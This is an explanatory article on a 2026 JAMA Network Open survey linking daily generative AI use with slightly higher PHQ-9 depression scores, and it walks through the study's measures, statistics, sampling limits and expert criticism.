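# Daily AI Use and Depressive Symptoms: The January 2026 JAMA Network Open Study and the Evidence Around It

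## What the study claimed and the terms needed to read it

On 21 January 2026, the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* published *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20,847 people. The roughly one in ten respondents who used AI at least once a day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms than those who used it less often or never. The team, led by Roy Perlis of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, surveyed each person once, in April or May 2025, so it could show that daily use and depressive symptoms were associated but not that one caused the other.

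The researchers asked how often people used AI and let them tick any of three purposes: personal use, work and school. They did not ask about emotional support, although much of the press described the finding that way. Someone who ticked "personal use" might have been planning a holiday or confiding in a chatbot, and the data cannot separate the two. The 30% figure covers all daily users, including those who used AI only for work.

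Chatbots already had a bad reputation in mental health when the paper came out. Perlis and colleagues cite three newspaper reports from August 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on ChatGPT users who developed delusions, *The New York Times* on a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, and *The Washington Post* on Illinois, which had recently banned the use of AI for mental health therapy. The respondents had completed the survey months earlier, so those stories cannot have influenced their answers. Perlis and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot built for mental health treatment had some benefit. In May 2026 the same team published a second analysis, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, in which they found no association between frequent AI use and later symptoms.

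### The depression questionnaire

"Depressive symptoms" here means a score on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, or PHQ-9, a one-page form that Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 clinic patients. It lists nine problems:

- little interest or pleasure in things
- low or hopeless mood
- bad sleep, or too much of it
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- a sense of being a failure
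- trouble concentrating
- slowed movement or speech, or the opposite, restlessness
- thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead

For each problem, people mark how often it bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points), so totals run from 0 to 27. Kroenke and colleagues put the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because doctors would find those numbers easy to remember. "At least moderate" therefore means a total of 10 or more.

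A score of 10 is not a diagnosis of depression. A parent with a newborn could score 12 by sleeping badly, feeling tired, eating poorly and having trouble concentrating nearly every day for two weeks. Major depression requires five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. Even then, Kroenke and colleagues expect a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode first. In their study, mental health professionals interviewed 580 patients without seeing their scores. Of the 103 patients who had scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had some other depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder.

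Larger studies had similar results. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) pooled 29 studies that compared the form with interviews of the kind clinicians conduct. A cut-off of 10 caught 88% of the people with major depression but also flagged 15% of the people without it. Most people do not have major depression, so that 15% is a large number. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of 44 studies, found that 24.6% of participants scored 10 or more, while only 12.1% had major depression by interview.

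In the January survey, 26.5% of respondents scored 10 or more, but this does not mean that a quarter of Americans have depression. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) quote an official estimate of 8.4% for major depression among US adults, and warn that counting high scorers as cases can overstate the true figure by a factor of two or three. But the questionnaire probably does not explain the whole gap between 26.5% and 8.4%. In the federal health survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, mostly from before the pandemic, 788 of 8,301 people (9.5%) reached the same cut-off on the same questionnaire, so the January survey seems to have reached an unusually troubled group or taken place at an unusually troubled time.

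Both groups filled in the same form, so daily users can still be compared with everyone else, but only on their symptoms. Where Perlis and colleagues write "at least moderate depression" in their abstract, the safe reading is "a score of 10 or more".

### Odds and risk

"30% higher odds" does not mean "30% more likely". Suppose 30 of 100 night-shift workers and 25 of 100 day workers have a headache today. The probability of a headache is 30% in the first group and 25% in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk ratio, 30/25 = 1.20, so night workers are 20% more likely to have a headache.

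The odds of having a headache are the number of people who have one divided by the number who don't. For night workers that is 30/70, or 0.43, and for day workers it is 25/75, or 0.33. Dividing the night workers' odds by the day workers' odds gives the odds ratio, 1.29. The difference between night and day workers in this group of 200 can therefore correctly be described as "29% higher odds", "20% more likely" or "five more headaches per hundred workers".

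The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. If 13 in 1,000 night workers and 10 in 1,000 day workers had headaches, both ratios would be about 1.3. They differ more as the outcome becomes common, and *Odds Ratios* (Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski, 2018), a guide for readers of medical journals, says the problem becomes more acute at a baseline risk of about 10%. *Estimating Risk Ratios and Risk Differences* (Holmberg and Andersen, 2020), a later guide in the same series, gives an example in which 50% of one group and 40% of another survive, making the risk ratio 1.25 and the odds ratio 1.50. In the January survey, well over 10% of respondents had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so the odds ratio overstates how much more likely daily users were to have one.

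*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a methods paper for health researchers, states that journalists and other readers naturally read "odds" as "likelihood", even when researchers have worded their result carefully. Harvard Kennedy School, where one of the survey's authors teaches, kept to "odds" in its summary of the survey.

### Regression, adjustment and confounders

A linear regression uses a formula to predict each person's PHQ-9 score from several facts about that person. Each fact gets a coefficient, which is the number of points it adds to the predicted score when everything else in the formula stays the same. In the January survey, the coefficient for using AI every day was 1.08. On average, someone who used AI every day scored about one point higher on the 27-point scale than someone who never used it but was similar in age, gender, income and the other characteristics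 in the formula.

Logistic regression does the same for a yes-or-no outcome, such as scoring 10 or more. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, so raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio. For example, a coefficient of 0.255 gives an odds ratio of 1.29.

Putting other facts into the formula is called adjustment, and its main purpose is to deal with confounders. *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure (here, AI use) and the outcome (here, symptoms). More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority. Elderly people with more vitamin D in their blood may do better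 on tests of physical function simply because healthier people spend more time outdoors in the sun. Loneliness could likewise be a confounder in studies of AI use if lonely people both talk to chatbots more and feel worse.

Adjusting for other factors can change an odds ratio, as an example from Norton and colleagues shows. Male doctors in the United States had 1.39 times the odds of receiving payments from industry that female doctors had, but men were more likely to work in the specialties that attract such payments. Adjusting for specialty and some other factors lowered the odds ratio to 1.28. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, household income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a rural, suburban or urban area.

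Researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and only as well as they measured it. The confounding that remains is called residual confounding. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* applies the term both to causes missing from the data and to causes that researchers recorded or modelled badly. Perlis and colleagues say they cannot exclude residual confounding, and mention psychiatric diagnoses from before the survey as one possible source.

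An odds ratio also changes with the other variables in the formula, even when those variables are not confounders. For that reason, Norton and colleagues advise against comparing the size of odds ratios from different studies. Ranking surveys of AI use by their odds ratios would therefore be a mistake.

Perlis and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.46. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and because the whole interval is above 1, the result counts as statistically significant. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, if researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly, and all their assumptions held each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 1.15 and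 1.46.

Greenland and colleagues add that very minor effects can be statistically significant in a large study, so a significant effect may not be important. A narrow confidence interval also does not rule out confounding. If unmeasured loneliness explained the entire association between AI use and symptoms, the interval would be the same.

### Kinds of study

The January survey is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one time. In a longitudinal study, researchers return to the same people later and can see whether the AI use or the symptoms came first. In a randomised experiment, they randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, so that the groups start out alike on average, including in how lonely they are. Other researchers study conversation records, either reading what people and chatbots wrote to each other or using software to sort it. These records are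 much closer to real use than a tick-box answer, though alone they may reveal little about the rest of a person's life. A case report describes a single patient in detail, and can show that something happened but not how often it happens.

With cross-sectional data, the direction of an association is often uncertain because the outcome may have caused the exposure, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. More and colleagues describe one case in which the cross-sectional design works well. Liquorice affects blood pressure so quickly that it makes sense to ask people what they ate yesterday and measure their blood pressure today. But this works partly because high blood pressure doesn't make people crave liquorice, whereas low mood may well lead someone to use a chatbot.

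Researchers had already studied social media with several of these designs, and its effect on mood was still disputed in January 2026. In a longitudinal study, *Association Between Social Media Use and Self-reported Symptoms of Depression*, Perlis, Green and colleagues (2021) followed 5,395 adults who began with few or no symptoms. Users of Snapchat, Facebook and TikTok had 39% to 53% higher odds of a rise of five points or more on the PHQ-9 by the next survey, but the researchers acknowledged that social media use might simply be a marker of people already vulnerable to depression. In *Irritability and Social Media Use in US Adults*, a cross-sectional survey of 42,597 people, Perlis, Uslu and colleagues (2025) found that the heaviest users were also more irritable, and thought that the influence might run both ways. Experiments had not settled the question either. In the January paper, Perlis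 and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which people felt better after a break from social media, but only by an "extremely modest" amount, and a review of abstinence studies that found no overall benefit.

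## How the survey was done and what it found

The January study's data came from a survey that researchers at Harvard, Northeastern, Rutgers and other universities have run repeatedly since April 2020 in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. It was first called the COVID States Project and later the Civic Health and Institutions Project, or CHIP50. Wave 35, which ran from 20 April to 27 May 2025, included questions about AI. Respondents had signed up for a general opinion survey, so they are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in AI or worry about their own mood.

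### How people came to take part

Participants chose to take the survey rather than being picked at random. According to the methods page that the researchers publish as COVID States, 22 vendors use various incentives to recruit people who are willing to fill in online surveys. An online platform, PureSpectrum, then directs these people to several surveys, and they choose one. The same team acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Prevalence and correlates of irritability among U.S. adults*, that this makes a response rate impossible to calculate. Nobody knows how many people skipped the survey, or how they differed from those who took it.

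The researchers control the mix of respondents by setting quotas in each state for gender, age, and race and ethnicity, based on census figures. In large states such as California and Texas, the quotas combine these characteristics, so there can be a separate quota for, say, Black women aged 25 to 34. In small states such as Wyoming and Alaska, where online respondents are harder to find, there are separate quotas for women, for Black respondents and for each age group.

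A CAPTCHA keeps out bots, and the researchers drop anyone who fails either of two attention checks, which tell people which answer to select. They also remove respondents who show several signs of careless answering, such as finishing very quickly, giving the same answer all the way down a list or reporting a household of more than 20 people. These checks remove only 1% to 3% of completed surveys. About 15% to 20% of people who start the survey don't finish it.

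The last step is weighting. If college graduates make up 20% of respondents but 25% of US adults, the researchers count each graduate's answers 1.25 times and everyone else's slightly less than once. They weighted the January survey by race and ethnicity, age, gender, education, region, and whether people lived in an urban, suburban or rural area.

### What "nationally representative" can mean here

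In their abstract, Perlis and colleagues call the sample "nationally representative" and, in the next sentence, call the survey a "nonprobability survey". These descriptions are in tension. In a probability sample, every adult has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can estimate how far off the results are likely to be. Those chances are unknown in an opt-in survey. The researchers can make the sample resemble the country only in the characteristics they measured.

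The sample may therefore contain the right share of Texan women in their thirties, but those who take online surveys for a reward may not be typical. They might be lonelier, more often out of work, or online more. Weighting cannot correct this. If unhappy graduates are more likely than other graduates to join a panel, counting each graduate 1.25 times gives more weight to a group that is unhappier than graduates in general.

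On their methods page, the researchers concede that significance tests and confidence intervals are "technically inappropriate" for nonprobability samples, but they use them as an approximation, which is common practice. The interval of 1.15 to 1.46 around the main odds ratio therefore does not account for any error from who joins online panels.

The project does have a good record on some subjects, according to two papers by its members. *Evaluating the generalizability of the COVID States survey* (Radford, Green and colleagues, 2022) found that the survey's estimates differed from those of other sources by 1% to 7%, with the larger gaps mostly in small states or where the questions differed. *Using Opt-In Non-Probability Surveys to Estimate COVID-19 Infection and Vaccination Rates* (Quintana-Mathe, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the project's estimates agreed closely with a high-quality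 probability sample and with reliable official data. It suggests this may be because the project recruited people with little trust in health institutions, who often avoid surveys.

A survey could measure vaccination rates accurately and still be wrong about mood or AI use. The methods page lists depressive symptoms among the subjects on which the project's results match other data, but 26.5% of respondents scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 9.5% in the mostly pre-pandemic federal survey.

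A skewed sample usually distorts a comparison between two groups less than it distorts an estimate of how common symptoms are. If unhappy people were twice as likely to take the survey whether or not they used AI, there would be too many high scorers among both daily users and everyone else, but the odds ratio would stay the same. The odds ratio would change if the combination of unhappiness and AI use affected who took part, for example if online panels especially attracted unhappy people who used AI heavily, and the survey cannot rule that out.

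### The questions

Perlis and colleagues asked, "How often do you use the following technologies or products?", and one of the items was "Artificial intelligence (AI)". People chose one of seven answers:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11,338 | 54.4% |
| Once or twice | 2,891 | 13.9% |
| About once a month | 1,227 | 5.9% |
| About once a week | 1,407 | 6.7% |
| Multiple times a week | 1,832 | 8.8% |
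| Every day | 1,053 | 5.1% |
| Multiple times a day | 1,099 | 5.3% |

The wording leaves people to decide for themselves what counts as AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about three in ten people said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Wording also changes how much use people report. In the same survey, 16% of adults said they used chatbots several times a day or more, but nearly 40% said they interacted with AI that often.

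Confusion about what counts as AI is probably not a serious problem for the January survey. The researchers also asked the question with terms such as "generative AI" and "large language models", and got nearly identical results. If many respondents had been counting their spam filters, far more than one in ten would have reported daily use.

A second question asked what people used AI for, and they could choose any or all of three options: personal use, work and school. David Harley of the British Psychological Society called these categories "not very informative" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, a collection of comments for journalists. Harley would have wanted to know whether people were seeking emotional advice, information or help with their writing. A one-line definition would have helped a little. Epoch AI's *Polling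 on AI usage* (2026), for instance, defined "personal use" for respondents as anything outside a paid job.

Besides the PHQ-9, respondents filled in two short questionnaires. The GAD-2 has two anxiety questions from a seven-question form. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more suggests generalised anxiety disorder. The Brief Irritability Test, or BITe-5, has five statements about the past two weeks, including "I have been grumpy" and "I have been feeling like I might snap". People rate each statement from 1 (never) to 6 (always), so totals run from 5 to 30. The test's designers tried to keep it from overlapping with measures of depression and anger.

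### Who used AI every day

Of the respondents, 2,152 (10.3%) used AI at least once a day. Among these daily users, 87.1% ticked personal use, 48.0% work and 11.4% school, and many ticked more than one. Only 277 did not tick personal use, so the survey contains few people who used AI daily only for work or school.

Daily use was most common among men, people aged 25 to 44, people in cities, and those with more education or money. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

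| Group | Daily AI users |
|---|---|
| Women | 7.9% |
| Men | 12.7% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 11.5% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 14.2% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 9.4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 3.7% |
| High school graduates | 7.0% |
| College graduates | 12.0% |
| Graduate degree | 19.0% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 7.1% |
| Household income $100,000 or more | 17.7% |
| Rural | 6.8% |
| Suburban | 9.2% |
| Urban | 14.5% |

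Because these differences partly overlap (people with graduate degrees tend to earn more, for example), the researchers also estimated each one with the others held constant. Men had 1.58 times women's odds of daily use. The odds ratio was 2.95 for a graduate degree compared with some high school or less, 1.93 for the highest income group compared with the lowest, and 1.47 for urban compared with rural areas. People aged 65 and over had about a quarter of the odds of those aged 18 to 24.

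The 10.3% equals 2,152 divided by 20,847, so it is the unweighted share of respondents and not an estimate for all US adults. The regression results, however, are weighted.

The survey's estimate of daily use may also be low. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), which used a nationally representative panel, put daily personal use at 14% and daily use at work at 15% in early April 2025, two weeks before the JAMA Network Open survey began. The two surveys' figures for non-use are closer, with 51% of NORC's respondents never using AI for personal activities and 54.4% of the JAMA Network Open respondents never using it at all. NORC interviewed only 1,245 people in that round, so its figures could be off by a few points.

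Since then, daily use has become much more common, although pollsters disagree about how common. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both give figures above 20% for early 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports far lower use in March 2026, based on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The highest figure comes from a technology trade association's study, described in Wham's *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (2026).

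| Source | Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | April–May 2025 | AI at least once a day | 10.3% |
| NORC | April 2025 | AI daily, personal use | 14% |
| NORC | August 2025 | AI daily, personal use | 19% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Chatbots daily | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | AI "almost every day" in the past month | 22% |
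| Edelman | March 2026 | AI on at least 6 days a week | 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | AI "almost every day" in the past month | 16% |
| Edelman | August 2026 | AI on at least 6 days a week | 19% |
| Wham | Published November 2026 | Generative AI every day | 30% |

Some of the disagreement must come from wording, because estimates from around March 2026 ranged from 8% to 24%, and actual behaviour cannot have varied that much within a few weeks. The trends also conflict. Use fell between spring and summer in the Annenberg surveys, even though most of the same people answered both times, but more than doubled between March and August in the Epoch AI polls. Epoch AI warns that changes in its wording may affect comparisons between its polls.

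Still, every estimate from the second half of 2026 is well above 10.3%. Daily use has also spread within each age group. In Pew's survey, 31% of adults under 30 used chatbots daily, as did 34% of those aged 30 to 49, 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those over 64. The January survey therefore describes daily users when they were a small and fairly well-off minority, and its findings may not apply to the much larger group who use AI every day now.

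### Symptoms

Before any adjustment, 32.0% of daily users scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. The average score was 7.4 for daily users and 6.3 for the rest. Daily users also scored slightly higher for anxiety (1.8 versus 1.6 on the GAD-2) and irritability (13.7 versus 12.9 on the BITe-5).

After adjustment for age, income and the other background characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). People who used it multiple times a day scored 0.86 points higher than those who never used it (0.35 to 1.37). The results for anxiety and irritability were similar.

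The researchers compared the odds of scoring 10 or more between people who used AI "every day" or "multiple times a day" and everyone else, including the 1,832 people who used it multiple times a week. The odds ratio was 1.29 (1.15 to 1.46). The point differences, by contrast, are relative to people who never used AI.

Symptoms did not keep rising at the highest level of AI use. The difference in symptoms from non-users was slightly smaller for people who used AI most than for those who used it once a day. The two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that the heaviest users felt better than the once-a-day users either. Perlis and colleagues' summary, that "greater levels of AI use" went with modest increases in symptoms, suggests a dose response, in which symptoms rise with each step up in use, but that pattern did not hold at the top of the scale.

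The results for the top two groups don't support the claim that more AI use means more depression, but they are limited evidence against it. Someone who opens ChatGPT four times a day could reasonably have answered "every day", so the top two answers may not separate moderate users from heavy ones very well. People who use AI all day may also be using it mainly for their jobs.

### Purpose of use

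To test whether purpose mattered, the researchers added yes-or-no terms for personal, work and school use to the regression. People who ticked personal use scored 0.31 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who did not (0.10 to 0.52). Work and school use were not significantly associated with scores.

The abstract by Perlis and colleagues lists personal use among the "highest estimates", which can only mean the highest of the three purposes, because the 0.31 points for personal use is less than a third of the 1.08 points for using AI every day. People who reported personal use also differed widely in how often they used AI. Of these 7,969 people, 6,094 used it less than once a day, and some of them had tried it only once or twice.

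The analysis does not quite support the statement in Lee's (2026) commentary on the survey, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, that the association "appeared strongest" among people reporting personal use. To test whether frequent use is more closely tied to symptoms among personal users, the researchers would have needed an interaction term, which lets the coefficient for one variable depend on another. They used interaction terms for age and gender, but for purpose they report only the separate terms, which measure only whether people who selected a given purpose had higher scores.

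The non-significant results for work and school use don't rule out an association. Only 707 people ticked school and 2,923 ticked work, so those estimates are likely to be less precise than the one for personal use, and a small association with work use could have gone undetected. On its own, the finding is little more than a reason to ask people in more detail what they use AI for.

### Age

In interaction tests, the association between AI use and symptoms did not differ significantly between men and women. It did differ significantly by age, so the researchers analysed each age group separately.

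| Age | Daily users | Difference in PHQ-9 score | Odds ratio for a score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 214 | Not significant | Not significant |
| 25 to 44 | 1,159 | 1.22 (0.70 to 1.74) | 1.32 (1.13 to 1.54) |
| 45 to 64 | 624 | 1.38 (0.72 to 2.05) | 1.54 (1.24 to 1.92) |
| 65 and over | 155 | Not significant | Not significant |

The Key Points box at the top of the paper says that the increase in odds was found "particularly among younger users". This is hard to reconcile with the results, in which the largest odds ratio was for people aged 45 to 64 and the youngest group showed no significant association. The phrase makes sense only if "younger" means anyone from 25 to 64. The longer abstract omits it and correctly names the two middle age groups. *How is AI use connected with depression?*, Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, correctly gives the 50% increase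 for middle-aged users but wrongly states that symptoms were highest among people aged 25 to 44.

The results also don't establish that middle-aged people are the most affected. The confidence intervals for ages 25 to 44 and 45 to 64 overlap a good deal, and a rough test based on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.26. This means a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the true odds ratios were the same.

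The lack of a significant association among the youngest and oldest respondents also calls for caution. The survey included only 214 daily users aged 18 to 24. If their scores varied about as much as those of the whole sample, the margin of error on the difference between them and others their age would be about one point in either direction, and weighting would widen it. A one-point difference, like the one in the full sample, could easily not have been statistically significant. The survey therefore does not show that daily AI use is unrelated to symptoms among young adults, let alone among teenagers, whom it did not include.

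Lee complains, fairly, that Perlis and colleagues barely discuss the age results. Lee suggests that people in midlife may turn to AI while under pressure from work, caring for relatives or strained marriages. This is plausible, but nothing in the published results tests it.

### Social media

Perlis and colleagues asked how often respondents used and posted on social media, because heavy AI users might simply spend a lot of time online. Adding both measures to the regression did not change the association between AI use and depressive symptoms. They take this as a sign that their results "do not simply reflect online behavior".

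The share of respondents counted as daily social media users is strangely low, at 19.9%. In the irritability survey that Perlis and colleagues ran through the same platform between November 2023 and January 2024, it was 78.2%, counting only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter/X. It is very unlikely that three-quarters of daily users stopped in about 18 months. The daily group may include only people who chose the top answer, "many times every day". In the earlier survey, 24.9% said they used social media "most of the day", which is much closer to 19.9%. This explanation is a guess, and Perlis and colleagues do not comment on the drop.

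The correlations are also odd. The researchers calculated polychoric correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of ranked answers go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. AI use had a correlation of 0.00 with both social media use and posting. Age alone ought to produce some correlation, since daily social media users in the irritability survey were on average almost nine years younger than other people, and AI use in the January survey was much less common among old people. Other differences could cancel this out, since daily social media users in the irritability survey were more often women and daily AI users in the January survey were more often men. But it would be quite a coincidence if they brought both correlations to 0.00.

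Harley also noticed the missing correlation and thought it might mean that AI "could be affecting a whole different set of users". It could also mean that the researchers measured or coded social media use incorrectly.

Adjusting for social media use adds almost nothing to the correlations, whether or not the measure of it is sound. Adding a variable to a regression changes the coefficient for AI use only if the variable is related to AI use. If social media use really has no relationship with AI use, it cannot be a confounder. If the measure is faulty, time spent online could still explain part of the association, and the adjustment would not have shown it. The published figures do not settle which is right. Even a sound measure of social media use would have left out gaming, streaming and everything else people do online.

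### The limitations the researchers gave

Because people opted in to the survey, Perlis and colleagues could not estimate a response rate or the bias associated with it, though they point to their quotas, weights and earlier checks against other data. An online survey could also miss people without internet access, but they cite Pew figures to argue that access is now widespread in all age, income and education groups. Their earlier paper on irritability reported that 88% of people aged 65 and over and 87% of people with incomes under $30,000 used the internet regularly in 2023.

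The researchers write that their results are consistent with personal AI use making people more depressed, but "equally consistent" with depressive symptoms leading people to use AI more, or with neither causing the other. They add that they could not rule out unmeasured confounding.

The survey's data are all self-reported. Surprisingly, the researchers do not list this as a limitation, although they did in their irritability survey, where they mentioned recall bias. Two of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre did raise it. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, noted that self-reports are known to be a poor measure of smartphone and social media use, and expected the same of AI. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, said that people with depression tend to overestimate their use of technology, which could create a correlation where none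 exists. Because the association is so small, even a modest error of that kind would matter. Checking for it would require logs of people's actual AI use, which the researchers did not collect.

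## How large the association is

Before adjustment, 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of everyone else scored 10 or more, a difference of about six people in every 100. Daily users were therefore 24% more likely to score that high (32.0/25.9 = 1.24). The 30% in the headlines comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 1.29 that Perlis and colleagues reported.

### From odds to people

Four steps turn the adjusted odds ratio into a probability:

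1. Of every 100 people who used AI less than daily, 25.9 scored 10 or more and 74.1 did not, so their odds were 25.9/74.1 = 0.350.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds for similar people who used AI daily: 0.350 × 1.29 = 0.451.
3. Dividing odds by one plus the odds gives a probability: 0.451/1.451 = 0.311, or about 31%.
4. Dividing the two probabilities gives the risk ratio: 31.1/25.9 = 1.20.

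"30% more likely" should therefore be "about 20% more likely", or about 5 more people in 100. The same calculation with the ends of the confidence interval (1.15 and 1.46) gives 28.7% and 33.8%, so the data are compatible with 3 to 8 more people in 100.

The conversion is approximate because it combines a weighted odds ratio with an unweighted share and assumes that everyone starts from the same risk. An odds ratio of 1.29 would move a 10% risk to 12.5% and a 50% risk to 56%. Averaging over people's different starting risks would give a slightly smaller difference, so "5 in 100" is, if anything, a little high.

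The odds ratio of 1.54 for people aged 45 to 64 also becomes smaller when converted to a ratio of probabilities. With a starting share of 25.9%, it would mean that depressive symptoms were about 35% more likely, though the starting share in that age group may be different.

### Points on the questionnaire

Researchers often judge the size of a difference by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. The standard deviation in this survey was 6.7 points, so the 1.08-point difference between daily users and non-users is about 0.16 standard deviations. The difference is 0.13 standard deviations for people who used AI multiple times a day, and about 0.05 (0.31 points) for people who ticked "personal use".

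A difference of 0.16 standard deviations is hard to see in a crowd. If you picked one everyday user and one similar non-user at random, the everyday user would have the higher score about 55 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference at all. (This assumes bell-shaped scores. Real PHQ-9 scores bunch up near zero, so it is only a rough guide.)

Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, studied how small a difference in depressive symptoms patients can feel. They interviewed 400 British primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. Each time, the patients filled in the PHQ-9 and said whether they felt better, the same or worse than at the last interview. Among patients with moderate symptoms at the start, those whose scores had fallen by more than about 1.7 points were more likely to say "better" than "the same". Those who felt better had improved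 by 21% on average.

Other methods give higher thresholds. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used data on 1,122 patients from two trials of depression treatments to estimate the improvement at which a patient had an even chance of reporting feeling better. It averaged 3.7 points, but it was 3 points for someone who started at 10 and as much as 14 for the most severely depressed. Psychological therapy services in England use a threshold of 6 points.

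The 1.08-point difference is smaller than all these figures, and even the top of its confidence interval, 1.62, is just below the lowest. The comparison is less reliable for people with few symptoms, who made up most of the survey's respondents. For a patient starting at 7, close to the daily users' average of 7.4, the method of Bauer-Staeb and colleagues gives a threshold of only 1 point, and for very mild symptoms it gives zero. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring improvement in people who have little room to improve. Kounali and colleagues likewise found that patients with mild symptoms were less able to tell "better" from "the same".

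The thresholds also describe a change in one patient over a few weeks or months, whereas the survey compared different people on a single occasion. Researchers often blur this distinction. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, a review of the terminology, lists an earlier review that used "minimal important difference" for both individuals and groups. Judged by the thresholds, one point is a small amount on this questionnaire, but some people could still be affected.

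### Small averages, individuals and populations

An average difference of one point could come from a few daily users with much more serious symptoms, rather than from every daily user feeling one point worse. For example, if nine in ten daily users scored the same as non-users and the other one in ten scored 11 points higher, the average difference would be 1.1 points. Daily users' scores were slightly more spread out than other people's (a standard deviation of 7.2 against 6.7), which is consistent with this explanation. But the wider spread could also occur without a severely affected group, because scores that bunch near zero tend to spread out whenever the average rises.

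For the same reason, the average is of very little use for judging any one user. Learning that someone uses AI daily would raise their estimated chance of scoring 10 or more from about 26% to about 31%. Roughly 69 in 100 daily users would still score below 10.

Small differences still add up across a population. Five extra people in 100 is 50,000 in every million daily users. A one-point shift would move everyone who would have scored 9 over the cut-off, and some of them may need treatment. Perlis and colleagues argue similarly, citing the speed of AI's spread and "the scale of use" as reasons for more research. This is a good reason to find out what causes the association, but the 50,000 would measure harm only if AI use caused the symptoms. If people who already feel low use AI more, they would be just as unhappy without it.

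### Why the age results are easy to misread

The association was significant among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24. This does not show that young adults are different, because the survey included only 214 daily users aged 18 to 24 and had a margin of error of about one point for that group.

If these young daily users had scored 0.9 points higher than others their age, the difference would not have been significant, whereas the 25-to-44 group's difference of 1.22 points was. Yet those two differences are only 0.32 points apart, far too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. If the true difference among young adults were 1.08 points, a survey with 214 young daily users would fail to detect it about four times in ten, and more often once weighting had widened the confidence interval.

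Perlis and colleagues' interaction test compares the age groups directly, so its significant result is better evidence that the association varies with age than the mix of significant and non-significant results in the individual groups. But a test across four groups only indicates that the association is not the same in all of them. It doesn't identify which groups differ.

### Ferguson's objection: effects near zero

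Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, told the Science Media Centre that the study provided "very little evidence" that AI use and mental health are correlated. He said most of the effects were near zero and suspected false positives. Even real effects of this size, he said, would be too trivial to worry about.

The association is small. The unadjusted difference in PHQ-9 scores between daily users and everyone else corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Daily use therefore accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in scores. The correlation is this low partly because daily users were only a tenth of the sample, but the same difference between two equal halves would still give only 0.08. Whether the association is too small to worry about depends on whether AI use is the cause and whether the difference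 is concentrated in a few people.

If "false positive" means a result of chance in sampling, the objection is weak. The confidence interval around the odds ratio implies a p-value of about 0.00003.

But a large sample protects only against chance. With 20,847 people, a correlation of 0.014 would be statistically significant, so even a slight bias in how people answered could produce a very small p-value. Ferguson's more serious argument is that people with depression overestimate how much they use technology, which would be a bias of this kind.

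### Ellis's objection: people misjudge their own use

David Ellis, the Bath behavioural scientist, objected that the paper's title refers to AI "use" when the researchers measured only self-reported use. He thought correcting this "may reduce what is already a very small effect to zero".

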